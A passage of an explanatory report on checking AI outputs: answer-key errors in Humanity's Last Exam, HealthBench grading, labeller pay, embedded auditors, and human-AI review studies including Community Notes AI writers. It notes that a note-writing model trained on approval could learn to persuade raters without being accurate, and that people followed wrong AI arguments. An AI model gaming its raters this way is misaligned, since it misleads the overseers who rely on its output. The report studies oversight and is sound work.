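*LLMpedia* (2026) compares Grokipedia with LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that the researchers generated with a language model. They split articles into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia and the wider web. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but its share of false claims was more than twice LLMpedia's. Using Wikipedia as the reference, the researchers could neither confirm nor refute 19.1% of Grokipedia's claims, compared with 13.3% of LLMpedia's. The researchers had an interest in their own system doing well, and they did not compare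 Grokipedia's error rate with Wikipedia's. Still, the results suggest that copying the style and structure of a well-checked article does not preserve its accuracy.

### Forbidding, rationing and automating

No study has measured the accuracy of all three encyclopedias in the same way, so we can't say which response produced the best articles. We can more easily see what each one depends on.

Editors can enforce a ban only if they recognise AI text, so it will mostly catch careless users. That suits the English Wikipedia, though the ban also forbids AI drafts from people who check every sentence. Losing some good drafts does less harm to the English edition because it already covers most major subjects. Under the same rule, the Korean edition would have lost about one new article in nine.

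Rationing works only if people use a tool that tags its output. A Korean editor who reaches the daily limit could switch to an ordinary chatbot, whose output carries no tag. A per-user limit also controls the total only while there are few users. If the limit were three translations a day, 20 editors could add at most 60 articles a day, but 200 editors could add 600. To keep the queue stable, the community would have to lower the limit as more editors used the tool, or set it according to how many translations reviewers had finished that week.

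Automated review depends on whoever runs the model. When volunteers leave Wikipedia's Articles for Creation, the others continue reviewing more slowly, and anyone can see the backlog grow. Grokipedia relied entirely on xAI's system for review, so all reviewing stopped when the system did.

An AI developer can hardly forbid its own model's output, so rationing and automation are more relevant options. Rationing is easier for a developer than for Wikipedia because the developer controls every copy of the model and can release outputs for sensitive uses only as fast as people can check them. If the developer automates the checking, someone outside the system has to be able to tell whether the checker is still working. Grokipedia normally took three minutes to decide, so a public display of the time since its last decision would have revealed the halt on the first day.

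## Expert labels on AI outputs: errors, disagreement and supply

Grokipedia let a model judge its own articles, but developers still rely heavily on people to evaluate models, and they recruit experts for difficult subjects. Some experts write test questions with fixed answers, some write criteria for marking longer responses, and some label outputs one at a time. Software may then reuse each judgment thousands of times, so careful checking matters.

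### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Once leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, the test was no longer useful for comparing them. In early 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, released a much harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 questions, 41% of them on advanced mathematics and the rest on other subjects, including the anatomy of hummingbirds.

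The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain how they built the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each contributor had to supply a question with one short, unambiguous answer, along with a detailed solution and their name and institution.

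Software then put the question to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that answer might have been right by chance.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts at submitting a question | More than 70,000 |
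| Questions that defeated the models and went to reviewers | About 13,000 |
| Candidates left after the first round of review | About 6,000 |
| Questions in the public test | 2,500 |

The reviewers had graduate degrees and picked questions in their own fields. One to three of them scored each question and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers approved the best questions and kept some back as a private test.

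This expert review was less strict than it looks. According to an earlier version of the same paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines, and they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The limit is understandable, because a research-level problem can take hours to check. If a full check took two hours, checking all 13,000 submissions would have taken 26,000 hours, or about 13 people working full-time for a year. Checking only the 2,500 questions that survived would have taken 5,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $500,000, the same amount the organisers offered contributors in prizes. Experts spend less time if they do the slow checks last, on the few items that other people will reuse.

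### The audit of the chemistry and biology answers

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, combining human review with an AI analysis of the literature. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

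One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and that nobody counts it as terrestrial matter. The models had answered incorrectly mainly because it was a trick question.

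The exam's makers had done their own audits before the release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and repeated the process on another 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the final public answers. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

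After FutureHouse's audit, a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when questions with a single dissenting reviewer counted as disputed, which the makers say is closer to FutureHouse's method. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one of them sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

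That is a good argument for having more than one reviewer. They also argue, less convincingly, that outsiders will struggle to confirm some answers in the literature because the questions draw on contributors' own experiments. But if only the author can confirm an answer, reviewers have to take the author's word for it. Even 18% is a lot for a test whose rules required unambiguous answers.

The makers also paid people to report errors after the release and checked each report, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, and Scale AI describes replacing some removed questions from a reserve pool. These corrections supplemented a pre-release review that had not checked the answers thoroughly.

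### Verified and refined versions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba rechecked the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution, and several models each tried the question eight times. Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions. For questions that seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections.

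| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The share of wrong answers may be lower than 73%, because some corrections concerned notation or a faulty explanation of a correct answer, and some questions stayed uncertain because the team lacked the right specialist.

Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues take these gains as support for their corrections, and they probably are. But they used models to help find and check the corrections, so scores would also rise if several models made the same mistake and the experts accepted it.

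The original makers have since produced their own refined set, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models, adopted it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 68%, compared with about 8% for the best models in the original evaluation.

Errors in the answer key matter more at these higher scores. If 15% of a test's key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85%, and a small lead near that ceiling may mean only that one model's answers match more of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions but 58% on its knowledge questions. The model may lack obscure knowledge, or the key may have more errors on the knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis does not explain how the makers chose or rechecked the questions, so we can't tell which from the scores alone.

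Automated grading won't reveal the mistakes in the official answers either. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a language model checks whether each response is equivalent to the official answer. The original exam's creators explicitly told their grading model not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the grading consistent, but a model that correctly contradicts the official answer gets no credit.

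### Why screening against models collects wrong answers

This can happen even if the exam's contributors were careful. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. The screen keeps both kinds of question and removes most of the easy questions with correct answers, so the share of wrong official answers rises.

Suppose experts submit 2,000 questions and 5% of the official answers are wrong, so 1,900 questions are sound and 100 are faulty. Suppose also that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the expert, so all 100 faulty questions pass the screen.

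| Share of sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 380 | 100 | 21% |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

In general, if e is the share of submissions with wrong answers and a is the models' accuracy on the sound ones, then:

faulty share = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The experts are equally careful in all three rows, so the test gets worse only because the models improve. Anyone who builds tests this way will need to check them more thoroughly with each generation of models.

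The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for Humanity's Last Exam. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the screen. If 15.4% of those had wrong answers, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 2.9% of all attempts. The true figure is uncertain because people may have tried the same question several times and later reviews removed some mistakes. Still, an error rate of around 3% among experts writing difficult questions would not be surprising.

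The best remedy is for a second expert to solve each surviving question without seeing the official answer. The models' responses can help decide which questions to check first, such as those where four models independently give the same answer and it differs from the official one. The responses should only set the order of checking, because the models may share a misconception.

The problem also affects audits of live AI systems. If reviewers collect the cases where a model's output differs from the reference label, they will find both model errors and label errors. Label errors will make up a larger share of these cases as the model improves.

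### How physicians marked health advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain needs several sentences of advice rather than a short exam-style answer. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) therefore has physicians write marking criteria instead of answers. A criterion might be that the response tells the user to seek emergency care, or asks how long the symptoms have lasted. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful or unhelpful behaviour. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

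The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, which 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to write. A language model, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria to each response, so they are as reusable as an exam's fixed answers.

To test the automated grader, the researchers had physicians judge whether responses met 34 general criteria that groups of physicians had agreed were important. They then compared the physicians' judgments with one another and with the grader's. Pairs of physicians agreed between about 55% and 75% of the time, depending on the subject. If half of all responses met a criterion, chance alone would produce 50% agreement.

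The grader did about as well as a typical physician. It scored 0.71 on a measure where perfect agreement is 1 and random answers score about 0.5, and it beat the average physician in five of the seven subject areas. This is good evidence that it can stand in for one more physician, but not that its grades are correct, because the physicians it was compared with often disagree with each other. The comparison also covers only the 34 general criteria, while nearly all the others each apply to a single conversation.

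Physicians agreed less often than Cochrane Crowd's volunteers did, but their task was harder because they had to judge, for example, how much context a worried parent needs.

### Telling error from disagreement

A label may be disputed because somebody made a mistake, because the question was unclear, or because competent people hold different views. Mistakes need correcting and unclear questions need rewriting, but forcing a single answer on a real difference of opinion hides something that users of the label should know.

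The number of disputed labels also depends on how many reviewers must object before a label counts as disputed. Suppose three reviewers check a correct answer and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting. At least one will object to about 14% of correct answers, but two or more will object to only 0.7%. Different counting rules could explain much of the gap between the 18% and 25% figures for Humanity's Last Exam. But a majority rule can miss real errors, because two reviewers can outvote the only one who knows the relevant paper.

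Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, a tool that keeps individual labels alongside the label a group agrees on. Wikipedia editors used it to label edits for testing vandalism-detection programs. Each person first labelled an edit individually, then the group discussed it and agreed on a primary label. People could change their own labels after the discussion. In the earlier system, one person labelled each edit, so nobody could see whether others would have agreed.

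Discussion helps show why editors disagree. If one editor points out something that the others missed and they change their labels, their first labels were probably mistakes. If the group finds that people understood "damaging" differently, it can clarify the definition. Participants in Kuo and colleagues' trial refined the definitions as they worked. If people still disagree after that, the disagreement is more likely to be real. Discussion takes much longer than voting, though, and a confident person may talk the others out of a correct answer. The record of first answers makes that easier to detect.

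High agreement among labellers can also mislead if they all come from the same group. Kuo and colleagues cite research showing that harmless phrases in African American English are systematically labelled toxic in datasets of online comments. Adding more labellers with the same background would not have helped, because they would have shared the misconception. Citizendium had a similar problem when it left its coverage of homeopathy to homeopaths.

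### What experts earn and how long they stay

Humanity's Last Exam attracted experts without hiring them. It offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for everyone with an accepted question. The prize money averages about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions earned no prize. Co-authorship of a *Nature* paper is valuable to a researcher, but it rewards writing a question much more than spending two hours checking someone else's.

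Developers who need continuous labelling usually pay contractors through recruitment firms. Mercor, one of the largest, has applicants submit a CV and take an interview with an AI. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Mercor was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That would buy about 17,600 hours of work a day, several times what a full check of the exam's 2,500 questions might have needed in total. For well-funded developers, money is therefore less of an obstacle than finding and keeping the right specialists.

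Pay is much lower for people who rate general chatbot responses, even when they have advanced degrees. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, paid its more qualified raters $28 to $32 an hour, while raters hired through other agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same kind of work. More than 200 of the contractors had recently lost their jobs, many without warning. One rater told The Guardian that month that the time allowed for a task, which included fact-checking long responses, had fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

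Other projects ended just as suddenly. The same month, Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 people, a third of its labelling team, because it wanted fewer generalists and more specialists. In November, according to press reports, Mercor closed a project for Meta with more than 5,000 contractors and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

These reports describe particular projects, often from the point of view of people who had lost work, so they cannot be used to estimate the industry's attrition rate. Some of the changes may also have been sensible, since a developer has little reason to keep paying for labels that a model can now produce. But sudden departures can make labels inconsistent, because labellers learn how to apply vague guidelines by discussing hard cases. A new team may read the guidelines differently, and the developer could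 mistake the resulting shift in labels for a change in the model. Asking the new team to relabel some old items would reveal the shift.

Wikipedia needed years to turn newcomers into reviewers, and people at Cochrane had to judge many records accurately before they became resolvers. A firm that hires by the project can add labellers within days, but it gives few of them enough time to learn to settle difficult cases.

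### Human reviews that a model wrote

Experts who stay may not do the judging themselves. Naito cites an estimate that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The estimate comes from Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education used. Pangram rarely flags human prose, so detection errors are unlikely to account for most of the 21%. It is less clear how many of these reviewers read the paper, reached their own verdict and used a chatbot only to write it up.

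Reviewers also let AI-written material through. Naito cites another analysis in which about one in twenty papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences contained at least two references that were probably invented. The reviewers had apparently not looked up those references.

AI-written reviews do the most damage to systems that rely on agreement between reviewers. If each paper gets three reviews, and each review has a 21% chance of being AI-generated, about one paper in nine would have at least two such reviews. When those two agree, the editor may be seeing the same model's opinion twice. The usual safeguards against lazy reviewers would not help much, because a model can write long, polite and detailed comments and may pass a test of easy questions with known answers.

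Paid labellers may also be tempted to have a language model do their work. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 people on Amazon's crowdwork site to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The study was small and covered one task that chatbots do well, but the models have improved a lot since. A developer that pays $85 an hour for a physician's opinion could receive the output of a competitor's model, or of the model it is testing. In the second case the model would be grading its own output, as Grok does on Grokipedia, but the developer wouldn't know.

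Labellers can fake a written justification more easily than an explanation in a short live conversation. The conversation takes more time, so it suits a random sample of labels better than the full set.

### Auditors inside the companies

A few outside experts now examine whole models from inside the companies that build them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

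OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address some weaknesses of other expert labels. An embedded auditor can ask how a company produced a result and follow up on something odd, which a contractor who sees one response at a time cannot do. The auditors also have a public reputation to protect. But they are only partly comparable to bank examiners, since a bank cannot choose its regulator or negotiate what the regulator may look at.

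A narrow redaction may remove a trade secret and leave the conclusion intact, though readers have to trust that it did. Delaying publication may be more harmful, because developers replace their models within months. A warning published after the next model's release will come too late to help users decide whether to rely on the old one.

METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. Six people can read only a tiny fraction of what a company's models write, so they have to choose which tests, records and complaints to examine.

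## Checking divided between AI and people

A developer with too few experts can have an AI system do part of the checking. This works only if people notice the system's errors or someone predicts which cases it will get wrong so that people can handle those. Researchers have tested both approaches since 2022. The social network X now runs a much larger service in which AI systems write many of the corrections and volunteers decide which the public sees.

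In their 2022 trial, Bowman and colleagues gave five people exam questions from MMLU and another five people questions about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read a whole story. With help from a chatbot that often made mistakes, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had by themselves. The researchers excluded the best participant in each group, who had outscored the model without help. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of non-experts, but it left only eight people.

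McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise AI-written code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people helped mainly by removing false alarms.

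### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for a way to divide checking between people and AI that would work better than either alone. The task was to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Carefully chosen raters had already classified each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used those classifications as the reference.

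The researchers built an AI checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. Then 475 people recruited through the website Prolific judged the same sentences, with an average of five or six people per sentence. When the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the people's majority verdict. Otherwise they used the checker's.

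| Sentences | AI checker | People's majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% correct | 80.6% correct |
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 (calculated from the rows above) | About 92% | About 82% |

The combination was right on 89.3% of sentences. It gained less than two percentage points over the checker alone because people decided only 15% of the cases. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but the combination also beat the checker alone at a range of other cut-offs.

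The checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, so people never reviewed those. Even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%. To find the confident mistakes, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, as Cochrane needs to check some of its volunteers' unanimous answers.

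### Assistance that misled people

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the checker could help people with the 280 difficult sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. If people did worse with the AI's help than without it on the sentences the AI got wrong, that would indicate over-reliance.

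| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Overall verdict and confidence only | Better than no assistance | Significantly worse |
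| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw the AI's whole argument did very well when it was right, but when it was wrong they made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Since the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out. Only search results with quotations clearly raised the overall average, from 69.3% to 73.3%. (The split figures imply an unassisted average nearer 67%, so the gain may be slightly larger.) People could still use a quotation from a reliable website when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

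The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, and people and AI combined reached 91.3% overall, with about 30% fewer errors than the checker alone. This is the study's best-known result. The gain over the earlier 89.3% can't be attributed to the quotations alone, because the unassisted ratings came from the first round and many people in the later round may have had practice by then.

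A third round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full argument with its confidence made people significantly less accurate. A team that introduces an AI assistant should keep testing it against unassisted work, because help that benefits beginners may make the same people less accurate a few months later.

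### Newer studies with harder tasks

The approach has since worked less well on a wider range of questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it on scientific knowledge, long documents, fact-checking and conversations in which somebody might be lying. Rishub Jain helped lead both this study and the DeepMind one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, and the combination of AI and people scored 69.3%, a difference of about four questions out of 952.

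People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division of the questions between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, which made it hard to tell which questions to give to people. The participants were not specialists, and specialists would probably have caught more of the model's mistakes.

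Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Almost all the benefit came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into parts and gave people the parts it answered with low confidence. This helped with reading and factual questions but not with detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the speaker was honest.

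*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising an AI agent that wrote code. The work they received was correct, had visibly failed or contained a hidden defect. Participants who missed a hidden defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The study is small, but it suggests that reviewers' stated confidence is a poor guide to which of their approvals need a second look.

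### Learning from what specialists can rule out

Some questions cross so many fields that no specialist can answer them. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such negative judgments.

Suppose a question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. The organisers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the organisers have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the organisers have ruled out one wrong answer. Because they chose the specialist at random, each of the K − 1 wrong answers was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

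Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of these questions on which the model picks the ruled-out answer. When the model is right, it cannot have picked a ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has a one in K − 1 chance of having picked the one that the specialist ruled out. Therefore:

q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options and a q of 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. On two-thirds of the questions the model gets wrong, it picked an answer that nobody had asked a specialist about.

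A negative judgment, which only rules out one answer, gives less information than a correct answer. With K options and an accuracy of A, the organisers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many negative judgments as correct answers to get an equally precise estimate. That is 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The method is worthwhile if specialists can rule out an answer in a minute but would need hours to find the right one, or could not find it at all.

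Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 92.7% when measured against the full set of correct answers. Negative judgments alone gave an estimate of 90.6%, and combining them with a small number of correct answers gave 91.9%. The researchers also used their estimates to choose between automatically designed AI agents, and the chosen agents beat several hand-designed ones. However, they reported the better of two ways of scoring, which makes that result look somewhat stronger.

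Software generated all the negative judgments from the known answers, so the experiments confirm the algebra but not that real specialists can rule answers out reliably. Even a small error rate would skew the estimate. If the true accuracy is 70% and 5% of the ruled-out answers are correct, q rises to 13% and the estimated accuracy falls to 61%. Experts disputed well over 5% of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, although ruling out one answer should be easier than writing a difficult question.

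Random selection also matters because specialists who could choose what to rule out would tend to pick obviously wrong answers. The model avoids those answers too, so it would appear more accurate than it is. Even when the method works, it estimates how often a model fails without correcting any of its answers, so it is useful for audits but cannot replace review.

### How Community Notes combines ratings

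Community Notes, which began at Twitter (now X) in 2021 as Birdwatch, needs no specialists. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Contributors need a verified phone number but no credentials.

Under an early rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so an organised group could push a note through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. The model predicts how each person will rate each note:

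predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. Software estimates all the terms from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. If people with one viewpoint like a note and people with the opposite viewpoint dislike it, the last term accounts for the difference. The helpfulness score is what remains, and X generally shows notes that score at least 0.4.

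In a simplified example, two camps have viewpoints of −1 and +1, and μ plus leniency is 0.4 for every rater. Note A has 90 ratings from the camp that likes it and 10 from the other. Raters in both camps like Note B equally.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in the first camp | 95% | 85% |
| "Helpful" ratings in the second camp | 25% | 85% |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 88% | 85% |
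| Effect of viewpoint | ±0.35 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule, but the new model shows only Note B. A team labelling AI outputs could use a similar model to find judgments shared by reviewers who usually disagree, though it would not catch a mistake that both sides make.

Broad approval does not guarantee accuracy, though some evidence is encouraging. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. The study covers only one subject, which has plenty of authoritative sources.

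### Few notes shown, and often late

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues updated their figures in 2026. Of the notes contributors had written since the start of 2024, 9.4% had "helpful" status, 87.1% still had "needs more ratings" status, and the rest had been judged unhelpful.

That middle status makes the shortage of raters look worse than it is. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the service, found in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of notes with that status had fewer than ten ratings, the practical minimum for a note to appear. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement. More raters would help with the first group, but might only confirm the disagreement about the second.

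Notes that do appear take a long time. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 65.7 hours between a post and its published note. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, gives a median of about six hours between when a note is written and its first verdict. The first figure includes the time before anybody wrote the note, and a few very slow cases raise the average. Either way, many people will have seen a popular post before the correction arrives.

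Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, found that contributors proposed notes on hard-to-check claims as often as on easy ones, but those notes received fewer ratings and were less likely to appear. They received fewer "helpful" ratings, with no clear difference in "not helpful" ratings, so raters seem to have skipped them more than they opposed them. The title's charge of laziness may be unfair, because raters also marked notes on difficult claims as incomplete more often.

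About 40,000 people a month were writing notes by late 2024, but the most active 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes since the start of 2024. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that the number of monthly authors fell by 8.4%, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025.

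Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether having a note published encourages people to keep writing them. They compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.4 with those who scored just below, since luck largely decides which side such a note falls on. They estimated that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by about 10 percentage points, from 69%, with a plausible range of −3 to +24 points. The researchers lean towards thinking that publication matters little, but the data are also consistent with a large effect. When X briefly stopped displaying notes in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level.

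### AI writers and human raters

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, while only people rate them. X accepted its first AI note writer in September 2025. On Grokipedia, by contrast, one model did both jobs.

X limits how many notes each AI writer can write per day, based on its results. After automatic checks on 50 trial notes, the limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes that became "helpful" minus the share that became "not helpful". A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. This protects raters better than a fixed limit would, because a writer that wastes their time loses most of its allowance.

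Two early evaluations seem to contradict each other.

| Evaluation | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| One AI writer and people writing about the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| All notes on X, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The first row comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) and the second from the R Street Institute, which concludes that the AI notes are better. But X offers AI writers only posts that users have already flagged or questioned. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study appeared twice as often as human notes in general. Much of the AI writers' advantage in the second row may therefore come from writing about posts where any note is more likely to appear.

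Li and Bakker's AI writer was also at a disadvantage because it usually posted after the human writers. Its notes had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the scoring model lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average. Raters probably did consider the AI notes somewhat better, though by much less than the second row suggests.

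The R Street Institute also estimates that enough extra ratings would add about 6,200 AI notes to the 5,673 that X had shown. It assumes that nearly nine in ten of the 7,040 notes with too few ratings would succeed, the same rate as among notes that had received a verdict. That rate excludes about 15,000 notes that X had held back because their support came mostly from one side. If those count as failures, only 26% of AI notes with enough ratings succeeded, and the extra ratings would add about 1,800 notes.

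X's own AI writer, Community Writer, has since become the largest. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became "helpful", while using 22% of the ratings. Per rating, it produced nearly four times as many helpful notes as all other writers combined. It uses one model to pick posts that are likely to need a note, others to reject weak drafts, and another to delete notes whose first few ratings suggest they will probably fail. Miller and colleagues report that the total number of helpful notes per day rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

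The most common complaint about AI notes is that they weren't needed. Raters gave this reason in about half of their "not helpful" ratings, for example when a note corrected a joke. The R Street Institute estimates that these ratings took volunteers 6,900 hours over seven months.

Depending on a few writers creates another risk. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote just over half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, replied that people clearly value these notes. But all these comparisons measure approval, not accuracy. Community Writer learns from notes that people found helpful, so it could become better at persuading raters without becoming more accurate. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study followed a well-presented AI argument even when it was wrong. Experts could test for this problem by checking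 the accuracy of a random sample of the AI notes shown on X.

X is also trying a feature called Collaborative Notes, which lets people improve a note as well as rate it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes the process: an experienced contributor flags a post, a language model drafts a note, and raters can suggest changes that the model uses to revise it. This gives raters an alternative to rejecting a nearly correct note.

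All of this still depends on volunteers to rate the notes. X can add AI writers whenever it likes, so losing raters would now do more damage than losing authors. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters may stay longer if more of the notes they rate appear, but they give no figures on how many stay or leave. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues followed authors, not raters.

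## A review pipeline for AI outputs, designed from the cases

None of these projects faced quite the same problem as an AI developer with far more outputs than experts, but several solved part of it. Their bottlenecks are easier to compare than their throughput totals, because the totals count different kinds of work. A volunteer can judge an abstract in seconds, while an encyclopedia entry takes far longer.

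| Case | Who reviews | When | Quality | Throughput | Bottleneck | Attrition | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nupedia | Experts | Before publication | Not measured | About 25 articles in 18 months | Ten approvals per article | Not measured; few people started drafts | Moderate; mostly the organiser's account |
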